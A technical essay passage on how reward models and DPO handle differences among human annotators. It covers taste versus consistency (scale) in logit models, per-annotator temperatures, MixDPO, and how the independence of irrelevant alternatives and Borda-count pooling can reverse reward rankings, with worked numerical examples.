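With classes, the algorithm only has to decide which of a few known profiles fits each annotator best. Ada and Ben, for instance, have opposite tastes and pick their preferred response 73% of the time. Each comparison between a long and a short response shifts the log odds towards the correct profile by 0.46 on average, so ten comparisons typically give odds of about 100 to 1. But everyone in a class gets the same reward function, which doesn't capture differences within the class.

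Estimating each annotator's coefficients separately is much harder, since it requires at least as many comparisons as there are features. With 15 comparisons per annotator and 4,096 features, hierarchical Bayes must rely on the population distribution in at least 4,081 directions.

Modelling correlations between tastes can help, because someone who dislikes long answers may also dislike bullet points. However, a full covariance matrix for 4,096 coefficients has about 8.4 million distinct entries to estimate. Simulation also becomes impractical, because a random draw from so large a space will almost never land near a particular annotator's tastes.

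McFadden and Train write the coefficients in a form that avoids much of this:

$$w_i = \bar w + \Lambda z_i$$

Here $\bar w$ is the average coefficient vector, $z_i$ is a short list of numbers for annotator $i$, and $\Lambda$ is a matrix that converts them into differences across all the features. With five numbers per annotator, the model has 24,576 shared parameters instead of millions, and we can use everyone's comparisons to estimate them. For a new annotator, we only need to estimate five numbers, which is close to the problem that Revelt and Train solved with ten choices. McFadden and Train report that, in simulation studies, such structures were flexible enough to capture quite complex differences in taste.

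Recent personal reward models use the same idea. Liu and colleagues give the example of a 2026 model by Lee and colleagues, in which the reward is

$$r(x, y; v) = v^\top \Theta\, \phi(x, y)$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ contains the features of a response and $v$ contains recorded information about the annotator. The matrix $\Theta$ has low rank, which means that the annotator's information affects the reward only through a few combinations. With 20 facts about each annotator and 4,096 features, an unrestricted $\Theta$ would have 81,920 entries, while one of rank 3 needs at most 12,348 parameters. The model can predict the preferences of somebody who has never made a comparison. But it gives the same reward function to any two people with the same recorded information, so it misses the differences in taste that economists introduced random coefficients to capture.

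Poddar and colleagues' variational preference learning (2024) infers the annotator's numbers from comparisons instead. One network, the encoder, reads a few of the annotator's comparisons and produces a probability distribution $q_i$ over $z_i$. Another network takes $z_i$ together with a prompt and a response and calculates a reward. Training adjusts both networks to maximise a lower bound on the panel log-likelihood:

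$$\log P(y_i) \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q_i}\Big[\sum_t \log \sigma\big(r(x_t, y_{w,t}; z) - r(x_t, y_{l,t}; z)\big)\Big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_i \,\|\, p)$$

where $p$ is the population distribution of $z$, normally a standard normal. The KL term keeps the estimate near the population unless the annotator's choices justify a departure, as the weighted average did in Revelt and Train's example. The bound is exact when $q_i$ equals the distribution that Bayes' rule would give.

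This approach replaces thousands of random draws for each annotator with one pass through the encoder. It also makes the choice of distribution less restrictive, because the reward network can turn a normally distributed $z$ into a distribution of tastes with several peaks. A common failure is that the reward network's output stops depending on $z$ during training. The encoder then returns the population distribution for every annotator, and they all share a single reward model again.

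Using only a few numbers per annotator limits the preferences a model can represent. The condition in *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* implies that a linear model in which tastes vary in five directions cannot reproduce every pattern of preferences among seven or more responses to a prompt. A developer can add directions, but each one requires more comparisons from every annotator. The numbers also may not measure taste alone, because they are estimated from logit coefficients, which are taste divided by noise. A method may therefore separate careful annotators from careless ones who want the same thing.

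## Telling differences in taste from differences in consistency

A logit coefficient is taste divided by noise, so doubling an annotator's tastes has the same effect on every choice probability as halving the noise. Repeating a comparison doesn't distinguish these cases, because the probability that an annotator gives the same answer twice is $\sigma(x)^2 + \sigma(-x)^2$, which depends only on $x$, the annotator's utility difference divided by the noise.

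Choices can reveal whether one set of coefficients is a multiple of another. Noise divides every coefficient in a set by the same number, so a difference in scale alone could turn weights of 2 on accuracy and 1 on brevity into weights of 1 and 0.5, but not into weights of 1 and 2.

### Comparing two groups

Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models*, warned marketing researchers that the unit of utility depends on the noise. They also presented a test for whether two groups differ in taste or only in scale.

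1. Fit a separate logit to each group and add the two log-likelihoods.
2. Fit one logit to both groups, but multiply all the coefficients of group B by a single number $\lambda$, its scale relative to group A. Analysts usually try a range of values and keep the best.
3. Double the fall in log-likelihood between these two fits. With $K$ coefficients, the separate logits have $2K$ parameters and the joint one has $K+1$, so equal tastes imply a chi-squared distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom.
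4. If the data don't reject equal tastes, fit the joint logit again with $\lambda = 1$ and double the further fall. This tests equal scale, with one degree of freedom.

Suppose each group judges 200 pairs that differ by one unit of accuracy and 200 that differ by one unit of brevity. Group A picks the more accurate response 176 times and the shorter one 146 times. Group B picks the more accurate response 146 times and the shorter one 128 times. Fitting each group separately gives coefficients of 1.99 on accuracy and 0.99 on brevity for group A, and 0.99 and 0.58 for group B.

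| Model | Parameters | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Separate logits | 4 | −437.37 |
| Same tastes, different scale ($\lambda = 0.52$) | 3 | −437.45 |
| Same tastes, same scale | 2 | −446.57 |

The statistic for taste is 2 × 0.08 = 0.16, far below 3.84, the 5% critical value for one degree of freedom. The statistic for scale is 2 × 9.12 = 18.2. Group B seems to want the same things as group A but chooses about half as consistently. If group B had instead picked the more accurate response 128 times and the shorter one 146 times, the statistic for taste would have been 13.4, and no single $\lambda$ could have accounted for the difference between the groups.

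A group can also look noisy because its members have different tastes. If the model leaves those differences out, the group's coefficients shrink, so $\lambda$ may reflect disagreement within the group as well as inconsistency. The test also treats choices as independent, although each annotator makes many of them. With the 4,096 features of a reward model, the test would have 4,095 degrees of freedom, so a developer would do better to test a few named features, such as length and accuracy.

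Health researchers still use the procedure. *Taste or Scale?* (2026), an article in Medical Decision Making, applied it to 500 simulated patients and 500 simulated caregivers choosing between cancer treatments. The simulation gave both groups the same tastes but different scales. The test correctly found no significant difference in taste (statistic 7.87) and a significant difference in scale (134.1). This shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not how often real groups differ only in scale. As a check, the article compared how much money each group would pay for each benefit, a ratio in which scale cancels. The difference for an extra month of life was almost significant (p = 0.054), even though the simulated tastes were equal.

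*Understanding Preference Heterogeneity in Digital Neurorehabilitation* surveyed 1,055 people, used latent classes to study taste, and fitted a separate logit in which scale could vary. *Exploring the importance of controlling heteroskedasticity and heterogeneity in health valuation* cites a review in which most published analyses of differing preferences had not controlled for scale. In *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*, Davis, Burton and Kragt use two surveys to show that the reported coefficients change with the analyst's arbitrary choice of normalisation, and give examples of papers that misread such coefficients.

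### Letting scale vary from person to person

Swait and Louviere's test needs groups that the analyst can name in advance. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, let scale vary across individuals instead. In their model, person $i$ has coefficients

$$w_i = \lambda_i \bar w + \gamma\, \eta_i + (1-\gamma)\, \lambda_i\, \eta_i$$

Here $\bar w$ is the average coefficient vector, $\eta_i$ is person $i$'s normally distributed departure from it, and $\lambda_i$ is the person's scale. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, controls how much the scale affects the departure. At $\gamma = 0$ the scale multiplies both $\bar w$ and $\eta_i$, and at $\gamma = 1$ it multiplies only $\bar w$.

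Scale has to be positive, so the model gives it a lognormal distribution with a mean of 1:

$$\lambda_i = \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\tau^2 + \tau z_i\right)$$

where $z_i$ is a standard normal variable. If $\tau = 0$, everybody has the same scale and the model is an ordinary mixed logit. If the departures $\eta_i$ are zero, people differ only in scale.

Fiebig and colleagues fitted these models to ten surveys about medical tests, mobile phones, pizza delivery, holidays and charge cards. In one survey, Ashkenazi Jews said whether they would take genetic tests for Tay-Sachs disease and cystic fibrosis.

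| Model of genetic test choices | Parameters added | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| One logit for everybody | 0 | −3,717 |
| Scale varies | 1 | −3,223 |
| Scale and general liking for each option vary | 7 | about −2,815 |
| Tastes vary, with correlations | 66 | −2,500 |
| Tastes and scale both vary | 68 | about −2,480 |

A single parameter for scale gives 40% of the total improvement. In the full model, $\tau$ is 0.45, so a person at the 90th percentile has a scale 57% above the average, and a person at the 10th percentile has one 46% below it.

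A model with varying scale had the best Bayesian information criterion in all ten surveys. In seven it was the full model, and in three it was the one in which tastes vary only in general liking for each option. An ordinary mixed logit did slightly better on the Akaike criterion in the two charge card surveys.

The pizza data suggest why the models with scale fit better. Of 328 people, 24 always chose the pizza with fresher ingredients and 27 always chose the cheaper one, whatever else was on offer. Others chose almost at random. A normal distribution has thin tails, so an ordinary mixed logit pulls its estimates for both kinds of people towards the middle. Fiebig and colleagues used each model to predict what would happen if one seller switched to fresh ingredients and raised its price by $4. The model with varying scale predicted that about 8% of customers would almost certainly choose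 that seller and 5% would almost certainly avoid it. The ordinary mixed logit predicted almost nobody at either extreme.

### Whether scale is what the model found

In *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* (2012), Hess and Rose answered no. Choices identify only the product of scale and taste for each person. If people differ in scale, all their coefficients rise and fall together, and a mixed logit with correlated coefficients already allows for this. Fiebig and colleagues compared the product of a lognormal and a normal variable with a plain normal distribution. The product has a more flexible shape, so it can fit better even if everybody is equally consistent.

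Hess and Rose tested this on 17,020 choices by 2,197 people in Denmark between routes that differed in travel time and cost. They fitted models with correlated coefficients, with and without a separate random scale.

| Distribution of coefficients | Log-likelihood without separate scale | With separate scale |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −9,654 | −9,347 |
| Lognormal | −9,327 | −9,324 |

With normal coefficients, adding a separate scale improves the log-likelihood by 307, which earlier researchers would have taken as strong evidence that people differ in consistency. With lognormal coefficients, the separate scale adds nothing, because the product of two lognormal variables is also lognormal. Hess and Rose attribute the remaining log-likelihood difference of 3 to simulation error.

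Fiebig and colleagues had tested their method on simulated data, and in 68 of 80 cases they could tell correctly from the Bayesian criterion whether scale varied. But in the simulations where scale didn't vary, tastes were exactly normally distributed. The test therefore provides little evidence about the problem Hess and Rose raise, that tastes with some other distribution could look like varying scale.

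*Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (Hess and Train, 2017) extends the objection to later uses of the model. In most applications, the departures $\eta_i$ are uncorrelated, so only the scale parameter can represent correlation between coefficients, and it absorbs correlation from any source. If annotators who like accurate answers also tend to like polite ones, the estimated scale will vary across annotators even if they all choose equally consistently. If the restricted model fits as well as a full mixed logit, an analyst can conclude only that the correlations look like those that scale alone would produce.

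Hess and Train advise estimating all the correlations, which is practical for dozens of coefficients but not for thousands. A reward model could still use a random scale to represent one common pattern of correlation with few parameters. Hess and Train accept such restrictions if they suit the data, as long as nobody interprets the estimated parameter as a measure of consistency.

The objection doesn't apply to scale that depends on something the analyst recorded, such as the group in Swait and Louviere's test, the length of a text or a question's position in a session. Hess and Rose recommend modelling scale with such variables, or with extra measurements of how carefully people answered. Even then, tastes might vary with the same variable.

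### What scale alone does to a pooled reward

Inconsistent annotators do less harm to a pooled reward than annotators with conflicting tastes. Suppose that everybody has the same reward function $r$ and that annotator $i$ prefers response 1 with probability $\sigma(\lambda_i\, \Delta r)$, where $\lambda_i$ is positive. The share of marks for response 1 is then

$$G(\Delta r) = \mathbb{E}_i\big[\sigma(\lambda_i\, \Delta r)\big]$$

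Each term in this average increases with $\Delta r$ and equals one half when $\Delta r$ is zero, so $G$ has the same properties. The majority therefore picks the response with the higher reward in every pair. A response with a higher reward is also more likely to beat any third response, so it has the higher Borda count, whatever mix of responses the developer compares. A flexible pooled reward model with enough data would rank all the responses correctly.

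A logit model would still get the distances between rewards wrong. If half the annotators have a scale of 2 and half have 0.2, a response whose true reward is higher by 1 is chosen 71.5% of the time, which a logit converts to a difference of 0.92. A true difference of 3 raises the share to 82.2%, which converts to only 1.53. Policy training with a KL penalty depends on these distances, so it would push too weakly towards responses that are much better. Estimating the curve $G$ from the data, as *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* proposes, addresses this problem because all the annotators share one reward.

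The result also requires every pair to have the same mix of careful and careless annotators. Suppose that response 1 is better than response 3 by 1 unit and response 2 is better than response 3 by 1.5. If careful annotators judge the first pair and annotators with a scale of 0.3 judge the second, 73% will prefer response 1 to response 3 and 61% will prefer response 2 to response 3. Both majorities are right, but a model fitted to these two pairs would wrongly rank response 1 above response 2.

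Pooling does more serious damage when scale goes with taste. Let 40% of annotators favour a long response by 1 unit and 60% favour a short one by 1 unit. If the 40% have a scale of 2 and the 60% have a scale of 0.25, perhaps because they are reading in a second language, the long response wins

$$0.4 \times 0.881 + 0.6 \times 0.438 = 61.5\%$$

of the marks. A minority determines the reward here because it chooses more consistently.

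### Random preference strength in DPO

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, bring random scale into direct preference optimisation. Standard DPO multiplies the difference in log-ratios by a fixed $\beta$, usually 0.1. MixDPO draws $\beta$ from a distribution $p$ and averages the choice probability over it:

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{\beta \sim p}\,\sigma(\beta\, \Delta_\theta)\Big], \qquad \Delta_\theta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

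Training adjusts both the policy and the parameters of $p$. In the lognormal version, each update averages over 16 random draws of $\beta$. In the gamma version, with shape $k$ and rate $b$, the average has an exact series. Expanding the logistic function into exponentials and averaging each one gives, for $\Delta_\theta > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\beta\big[\sigma(\beta \Delta_\theta)\big] = 1 + \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} (-1)^n \left(\frac{b}{b + n\Delta_\theta}\right)^{k}$$

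Imai and colleagues add up 1,000 terms. The lognormal version takes about 2% longer to train than DPO and the gamma version about 10% longer.

They trained two small language models, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-1B, on PRISM, the English part of Community Alignment, and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH). GPT-4-Turbo then compared each model's responses to 425 test prompts with those of the model before preference training. The table shows win rates.

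| Data and model | DPO | MixDPO, lognormal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Anthropic HH, Pythia | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic HH, Llama | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

The headline gain of 11.2 percentage points comes from the gamma version on PRISM with Pythia. The paper's appendix gives 58.7% for DPO and 64.0% for the gamma version in the same setting, a gain of only 5.3 points. The gamma version also loses 11 and 17 points on Anthropic's data, so the lognormal version looks safer. In the appendix, a lognormal distribution with fixed parameters wins 63.5% on PRISM with Pythia, and the learned one wins 61.0%. At least in that case, the improvement did not come from learning how preference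 strength varies.

Imai and colleagues also measured the margin, the difference in log-probability between an annotator's preferred response and the other one. On PRISM with Pythia, both versions gave a higher average margin than DPO across groups defined by age, gender, education and employment, and for all three types of conversation in the dataset. The average that gives each group equal weight was also higher.

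However, the new loss alone may produce larger margins. At $\Delta_\theta = 60$, standard DPO predicts a 0.25% chance that the annotator picks the other response, while the gamma version at its starting values ($k = 2$, $b = 16.7$) predicts 3.7%. The gamma version's gradient is about four times as large there, so training continues to widen gaps that DPO would barely change. Margins can therefore grow for every group without the policy ranking more pairs correctly.

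The paper treats the learned variance of $\beta$ as a measure of how much preference strength varies in a dataset. This variance was lowest for Anthropic's data and generally highest for Community Alignment. But halving every $\beta$ and doubling the policy's log-ratios leaves the loss unchanged, so the comparisons alone don't determine the size of $\beta$ or its variance. The mean of $\beta$ also fell on Anthropic's data, which alone would lower the variance. Variance divided by the squared mean would be a better measure, although Hess and Rose's objection would still apply.

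MixDPO also draws a new $\beta$ for each comparison rather than for each annotator, so it does not use the panel data in PRISM. In effect, it replaces the logistic curve with the curve $G$ from the pooling example.

Because $\beta$ is always positive, $G$ exceeds one half whenever the reward difference is positive. Every simulated annotator therefore prefers the same response, some more firmly than others. If half the annotators have a coefficient of 2 on length and half have −2, the best MixDPO can do is set the reward difference to zero and predict an even split, as the pooled logit does. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model the strength of preferences, not their direction. The method may help with annotators who differ in consistency, but it cannot represent those who want opposite things.

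### A temperature for each annotator

When a dataset identifies its annotators, a developer can estimate a separate scale for each one. Machine-learning researchers call this scale a temperature, a rationality parameter or a measure of expertise. In the version Liu and colleagues describe, annotator $j$ has scale $\lambda_j$ and prefers response 1 with probability $\sigma(\lambda_j\, \Delta r)$, and everybody shares the reward $r$. They object that a single scale per person is too rigid, because someone may judge code reliably and poetry badly. Newer models let the scale vary with the type of prompt or the annotator's background.

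Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, allow the number to be negative. Their method learns a reward for simulated robots and a trust value for each annotator together. With the reward fixed, the loss changes with annotator $j$'s trust value at the rate

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \lambda_j} = \sum_{\text{pairs}} \big[\sigma(\lambda_j\, \Delta r) - y\big]\, \Delta r$$

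where $y$ is 1 if the annotator chose response 1 and 0 otherwise. Agreement with the current reward pushes trust up, random answers pull it towards zero, and consistent disagreement makes it negative. The model then counts a vote for one behaviour as evidence for the other.

Reversing the sign of the reward and of every trust value leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so the data cannot be used to tell reliable annotators from adversarial ones. Training starts with equal trust in all annotators, so it follows the majority. In synthetic tests where most annotators were reliable, the method found the correct sign about 99% of the time. It also trained better policies than standard methods on four control tasks with adversarial or noisy annotators.

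Reversing an annotator's votes makes sense for sabotage, when the annotator is avoiding a correct answer, but it would be a serious mistake when annotators differ in taste. If most people like long answers and some consistently prefer short ones, the method would count the minority's votes as further evidence for long answers.

Positive temperatures also mistake dissent for carelessness, though less drastically. Suppose the shared reward has Ada's weights, 2 on accuracy and 1 on brevity, while Ben has weights of 1 and 2. Both have noise of 1, and the features are independent and normal with a variance of 1. Ben's weights split into a multiple of Ada's and a remainder that is uncorrelated with her preferences:

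$$(1, 2) = 0.8 \times (2, 1) + (-0.6,\ 1.2)$$

The model treats the remainder, which has a variance of 1.8, as noise. The attenuation formula of Yatchew and Griliches therefore multiplies 0.8 by $1/\sqrt{1 + 1.8/3.29} = 0.80$, giving Ben a temperature of about 0.64. He is as consistent as Ada, but the model estimates him to be a third less reliable because he disagrees with her.

Ratings on a numerical scale create a related problem, since one person may use the whole range from 0 to 100 and another only 60 to 80. *PEBS* (2026) corrects for this by giving each annotator a separate shift and stretch, and pulling both towards the group average. A narrow range of scores does not by itself show that an annotator is careless or has weak preferences.

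### What low consistency can mean

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) interprets the temperature as an annotator's commitment to the job. It also describes a model in which an annotator answers properly with probability $q$ and guesses otherwise. In that model, an annotator who guesses a fifth of the time picks the better response at most 90% of the time, however large the difference in reward. With a temperature of 0.5 and no guessing, accuracy approaches 100% as the difference grows, and is already 99% at a difference of 10. Questions with an obvious answer can therefore detect guessing, while comparisons between similar responses may not distinguish it from a low temperature.

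An annotator can be consistent without being careful. One who always picks the longer response may prefer length or may be saving time. *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics* notes that choice researchers have no standard for how many failed checks make a respondent's data unacceptable. Its survey asked people who failed such checks about their choices.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes scoring annotators on whether their answers survive a delay, a change of wording and a change of order, and whether they agree across related questions. A developer could then multiply each annotator's part of the loss by the resulting reliability score:

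$$L = \sum_a \text{Reliability}_a \cdot L_a$$

The effect of these weights depends on why an annotator is inconsistent.

If annotators share the same tastes and differ only in carelessness, the weights make the estimates more precise. When two responses are close in reward, an annotator with a scale of 0.25 provides only a sixteenth as much information about it as one with a scale of 1. Since pooling already ranks responses correctly in this case, the developer could get the same precision by collecting more comparisons instead.

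Difficult prompts can also make annotators less consistent. A doctor who judges hard medical questions may contradict their own earlier answers more often than someone who judges greetings. Giving the doctor less weight removes information about the prompts where it is scarcest. *Exploring the importance of controlling heteroskedasticity and heterogeneity in health valuation* similarly separates variance that comes from the type or order of tasks from differences in preference. A developer can compare annotators on the same prompts, or let the noise depend on the prompt as Khorasani and colleagues do.

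An indifferent annotator may answer inconsistently while paying full attention. Suppose everybody gives accuracy a weight of 1, while 30% give politeness a weight of 2 and the rest don't care about it. The average weight on politeness is 0.6. Annotators who don't care will answer at random when two responses differ only in politeness. If the developer discards their answers to those questions as unreliable, politeness gets a weight of 2, twice the weight of accuracy.

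Reliability weights can also reverse a pooled reward. In the earlier example, 70% of annotators favour response 1 by 1 unit, 30% favour response 2 by 5 units, and everybody has noise of 1. Members of the majority repeat their answer 61% of the time and members of the minority 99%. Using these rates as weights lowers response 1's share of the marks from 51.4% to 43.4%, so the reward now favours response 2, as average utility does. But if the minority favoured response 2 by only 1 unit and had noise of 0.2, every mark and every repeated answer would have the same probability. Average utility would then favour response 1 by 0.4, and the same weights would turn a correct ranking into a wrong one.

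## Choices among several responses and the independence of irrelevant alternatives

Developers can ask annotators to pick the best of three or four responses instead of two. This yields more information per prompt and can reveal differences in taste that anonymous pairwise comparisons hide. The logit formula also covers these larger choices, but it assumes that the odds between two responses stay the same whichever other responses are shown. When some responses are near copies of each other, that assumption can cause a pooled reward model to give higher scores to responses that most annotators dislike.

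### Two conditions with one name

Write $P(i \mid S)$ for the probability of choosing option $i$ from a set $S$. In a logit, the odds between two options are

$$\frac{P(i \mid S)}{P(j \mid S)} = \frac{e^{V_i} / \sum_{k \in S} e^{V_k}}{e^{V_j} / \sum_{k \in S} e^{V_k}} = e^{V_i - V_j}$$

The sums cancel, so the other options in $S$ have no effect on these odds. This is Luce's independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

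Bierlaire's *Nested logit* gives the standard counterexample to Luce's IIA. A car and a red bus take equally long, and half of the travellers choose each. The bus company then paints half of its buses blue. Under IIA, the odds between the car and a red bus must stay at 1 to 1. Since the red and blue buses are equally attractive, each of the three options gets a third of the travellers, and the car's share falls from 50% to 33% even though only the colour of some buses has changed. In reality, the drivers would keep driving, so the shares would be 50%, 25% and 25%, and the odds between the car and a red bus would rise to 2 to 1.

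Stata's manual attributes IIA to the assumption that the random parts are independent. That assumption fails for the two buses, as it did for Ben's two short responses in the first section.

A population can violate Luce's IIA even if every person in it satisfies it. Suppose half of the annotators favour a long response over a short one by 2 units of utility, the other half favour the short one by 2, and everyone chooses according to a logit model. The long response wins half of the pairwise comparisons. If a paraphrase of the short response is added to the set, the annotators who favour the long response pick it 78.7% of the time and the others pick it 6.3% of the time, for an average of 42.5%. The odds of choosing the long response over the original short one rise from 1 to about 1.5.

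The economist Kenneth Arrow also used the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for a condition on rules that combine individual rankings into a group ranking. It requires the group's order of two options to depend only on how each person orders those two.

| | Luce's IIA | Arrow's IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Choice probabilities | A rule for combining rankings |
| What changes | The options on offer | People's opinions of the other options |
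| What must stay the same | The odds between two options | The group's order of two options |
| Pooled logit | Its predictions always satisfy the condition | Its ranking can violate the condition |

Papers on reward learning use "IIA" for both Luce's condition and Arrow's. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses it for Luce's, while *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) defines it as Arrow's. A pooled logit assumes Luce's condition for people who don't satisfy it, and it ranks responses by Borda count, which violates Arrow's condition.

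### How a third response reorders the other two

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, to name a favourite colour. In their simulated population, 40% ranked red first, green second and blue last, and 60% ranked blue first, red second and green last. They ran ordinary reward modelling and reinforcement learning on 2,048 comparisons. The trained model almost always answered blue when the comparisons covered only red and blue, but almost always answered red when they also covered green.

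The Borda count explains the switch. Red beats green every time and blue 40% of the time, so it wins 70% of its comparisons. Blue beats both red and green 60% of the time, so it wins 60% of its comparisons. Adding green helped red, although nobody ranks green first.

This experiment changes the options on offer, whereas Arrow's condition keeps them fixed. The pooled reward violates that condition too, as a small change to the example shows. If all three colours stay on offer but the people who prefer red move green from second place to last, blue beats green every time and wins 80% of its comparisons. Red still wins 70%, so the pooled reward puts blue first again, even though nobody has changed their mind about red and blue.

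A variant of Shirali and colleagues' earlier example shows that the same thing can happen with noisy choices. Response 2 (utilities of 1 and 9 for two equally large groups) still narrowly beats response 1 (6 and 3) in direct comparisons, but response 3 now has a utility of 2 for everybody. Response 1 beats response 3 86% of the time, while response 2 beats it only 63% of the time. The Borda counts become 0.62 for response 1 and 0.55 for response 2, so the pooled reward reverses their order. If response 3 instead had a utility of −10 for everybody, the other two would beat it almost every time, and the pooled reward would rank response 2 first again.

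Replacing the Borda count with another voting rule can't fully solve this. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule based only on people's rankings can both satisfy the condition and respect unanimous preferences, unless it always follows one person. The theorem doesn't apply to ranking by average utility, because that method uses strength of preference. It ranks responses 1 and 2 using only people's utilities for those two.

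Maura-Rivero and colleagues avoid it by allowing a random outcome. They propose the maximal lottery, a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats in pairwise majority votes. If one response beats every other by majority, it gets a probability of one. A model trained with their method kept answering blue whether or not green was included. However, a maximal lottery ignores how strongly people feel. In the earlier example where 70% mildly favour response 1 and 30% strongly favour response 2, it would always give response 1, because that response gets 51.4% of the marks.

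### One concise response against three informative ones

Luce's condition causes a different reversal, which appears when annotators choose from more than two responses. Suppose 60% of annotators like informative answers, 40% like concise ones, and nobody minds which of several similar answers they get. Each query shows one concise response and three informative ones. The informative responses split their supporters and win 20% of choices each, while the concise response wins 40%. To match these shares, the logit has to set

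$$r_{\text{concise}} - r_{\text{informative}} = \log\frac{0.40}{0.20} = \log 2 \approx 0.69$$

If the same annotators had compared one response of each kind, the informative one's reward would have been higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Training a policy on the wrong reward with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ would multiply the odds of a concise answer by about 1,000.

A concise response that wins 40% of choices against one informative response has odds of 2 to 3. Under Luce's IIA, it should keep those odds against each of three informative responses, and so win 2 choices in 11, or 18%. (Xu and colleagues mistakenly give this prediction as two thirds.) But it still wins 40%, and the logit can fit that share only by giving the concise response a higher reward.

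More generally, let a share $p$ of annotators prefer the kind of response that appears $m$ times, against a single response of the other kind. The minority's response gets the higher reward if

$$\log\frac{m(1-p)}{p} > 0, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p < \frac{m}{m+1}$$

With three informative responses, the ranking therefore reverses whenever the majority is smaller than 75%. With nine, it reverses even when the majority is 89%.

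Xu and colleagues tested this with the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to answer in one short sentence, while GPT-4 added details about Oppenheimer. They sampled 100 responses from each model for training and another 100 for testing. They also used GPT-4 to simulate the annotators, instructing it to look for an informative answer in 70% of the choices and a concise one in the other 30%. It picked a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time, whether it was choosing between two responses or among four.

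The researchers then trained two reward models, each based on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, on two sets of 800 queries, one set per model. Each query had one response from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4 in the first set, and one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4 in the second. They tested both reward models on 1,000 new pairs.

| Responses per training query | Accuracy on test pairs | Response that usually scores higher |
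|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 70% | GPT-4's |
| 4 | Below 50% | GPT-3.5's |

An accuracy of 70% is about the best possible when 30% of the simulated annotators want the opposite. The reversal fits the formula, since 70% is slightly below 75%. A majority of 80% would have kept the right order, but with a gap of 0.29 instead of the 1.39 that pairwise comparisons would give.

Xu and colleagues report only one prompt and say that others gave similar results. They deliberately made the mix of responses uneven. If every query instead had two responses of each kind, and 60% of annotators preferred informative ones, each informative response would get 30% of the choices and each concise one 20%. The logit gap would then be 0.41, the same as with pairs.

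Developers rarely balance queries like this, because a language model writes the responses at random. To study that case, Xu and colleagues use what they call a dichotomy model. It has two kinds of message and two types of person, and each type gets a reward of 1 from its own kind and 0 from the other. Suppose the language model writes the majority's kind with probability $\zeta$, and each query shows $k$ independent responses. They prove that for $k \ge 3$, the minority's kind gets the higher reward if the majority's share of the population is below

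$$F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^k}{1 - \zeta^k - (1-\zeta)^k}$$

This is the average proportion of responses that are of the majority's kind, among queries that include both kinds. In effect, the logit assigns the higher reward to whichever kind's share of people's choices exceeds its share of the responses shown. The thresholds below are for a language model that writes the majority's kind 80% of the time.

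| Responses per query | Majority needed for the right order |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 5 | 70% |

In simulations with this language model and a 60% majority, both reward learning and DPO produced policies that almost always wrote the kind of response the majority preferred if they were trained on pairs, and the kind the minority preferred if they were trained on larger sets of responses. The results were this extreme partly because the KL penalty in the simulations fades as the dataset grows. With a fixed penalty, the policy would shift in the same direction, but by a limited amount.

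The threshold rises as the language model gets better at writing what most people want, and it approaches 75% with four responses per query. Successful training could therefore spoil the next round of data, because each query would contain more informative responses and the annotators who prefer them would split their choices among them.

Some training methods fail in a similar way even with pairs. Inclusive learning trains a policy so that the relative probability of two responses matches the shares of people who prefer them. If 60% of people prefer one kind of message to another, each message of the preferred kind gets 1.5 times the probability of each message of the other kind. But if there are 10 ways to write the preferred kind and 100 ways to write the other, the total probabilities are in the ratio 15 to 100, and the policy writes the preferred kind only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues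 expect this to favour long answers, since there are more ways to phrase them. They prove that sequence likelihood calibration, a related method, has the same problem. DPO trained on pairs avoids it because its implicit reward is based on the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's, and the reference policy's probability is already divided among the paraphrases.

### What pairs still assume

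With only two responses per query, Luce's condition has nothing to say about any single choice. It still restricts how different pairs fit together. A logit's log-odds are reward differences, so they must add up along a chain:

$$\log\frac{P(1 \text{ beats } 2)}{P(2 \text{ beats } 1)} = \log\frac{P(1 \text{ beats } 3)}{P(3 \text{ beats } 1)} + \log\frac{P(3 \text{ beats } 2)}{P(2 \text{ beats } 3)}$$

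The annotators who like informative or concise answers satisfy this equation. Any informative response is preferred to any concise one by 0.41 in log-odds, and two responses of the same kind tie. The pooled logit can fit all these pairs perfectly, which is why pairs caused no problems in the Oppenheimer experiment.

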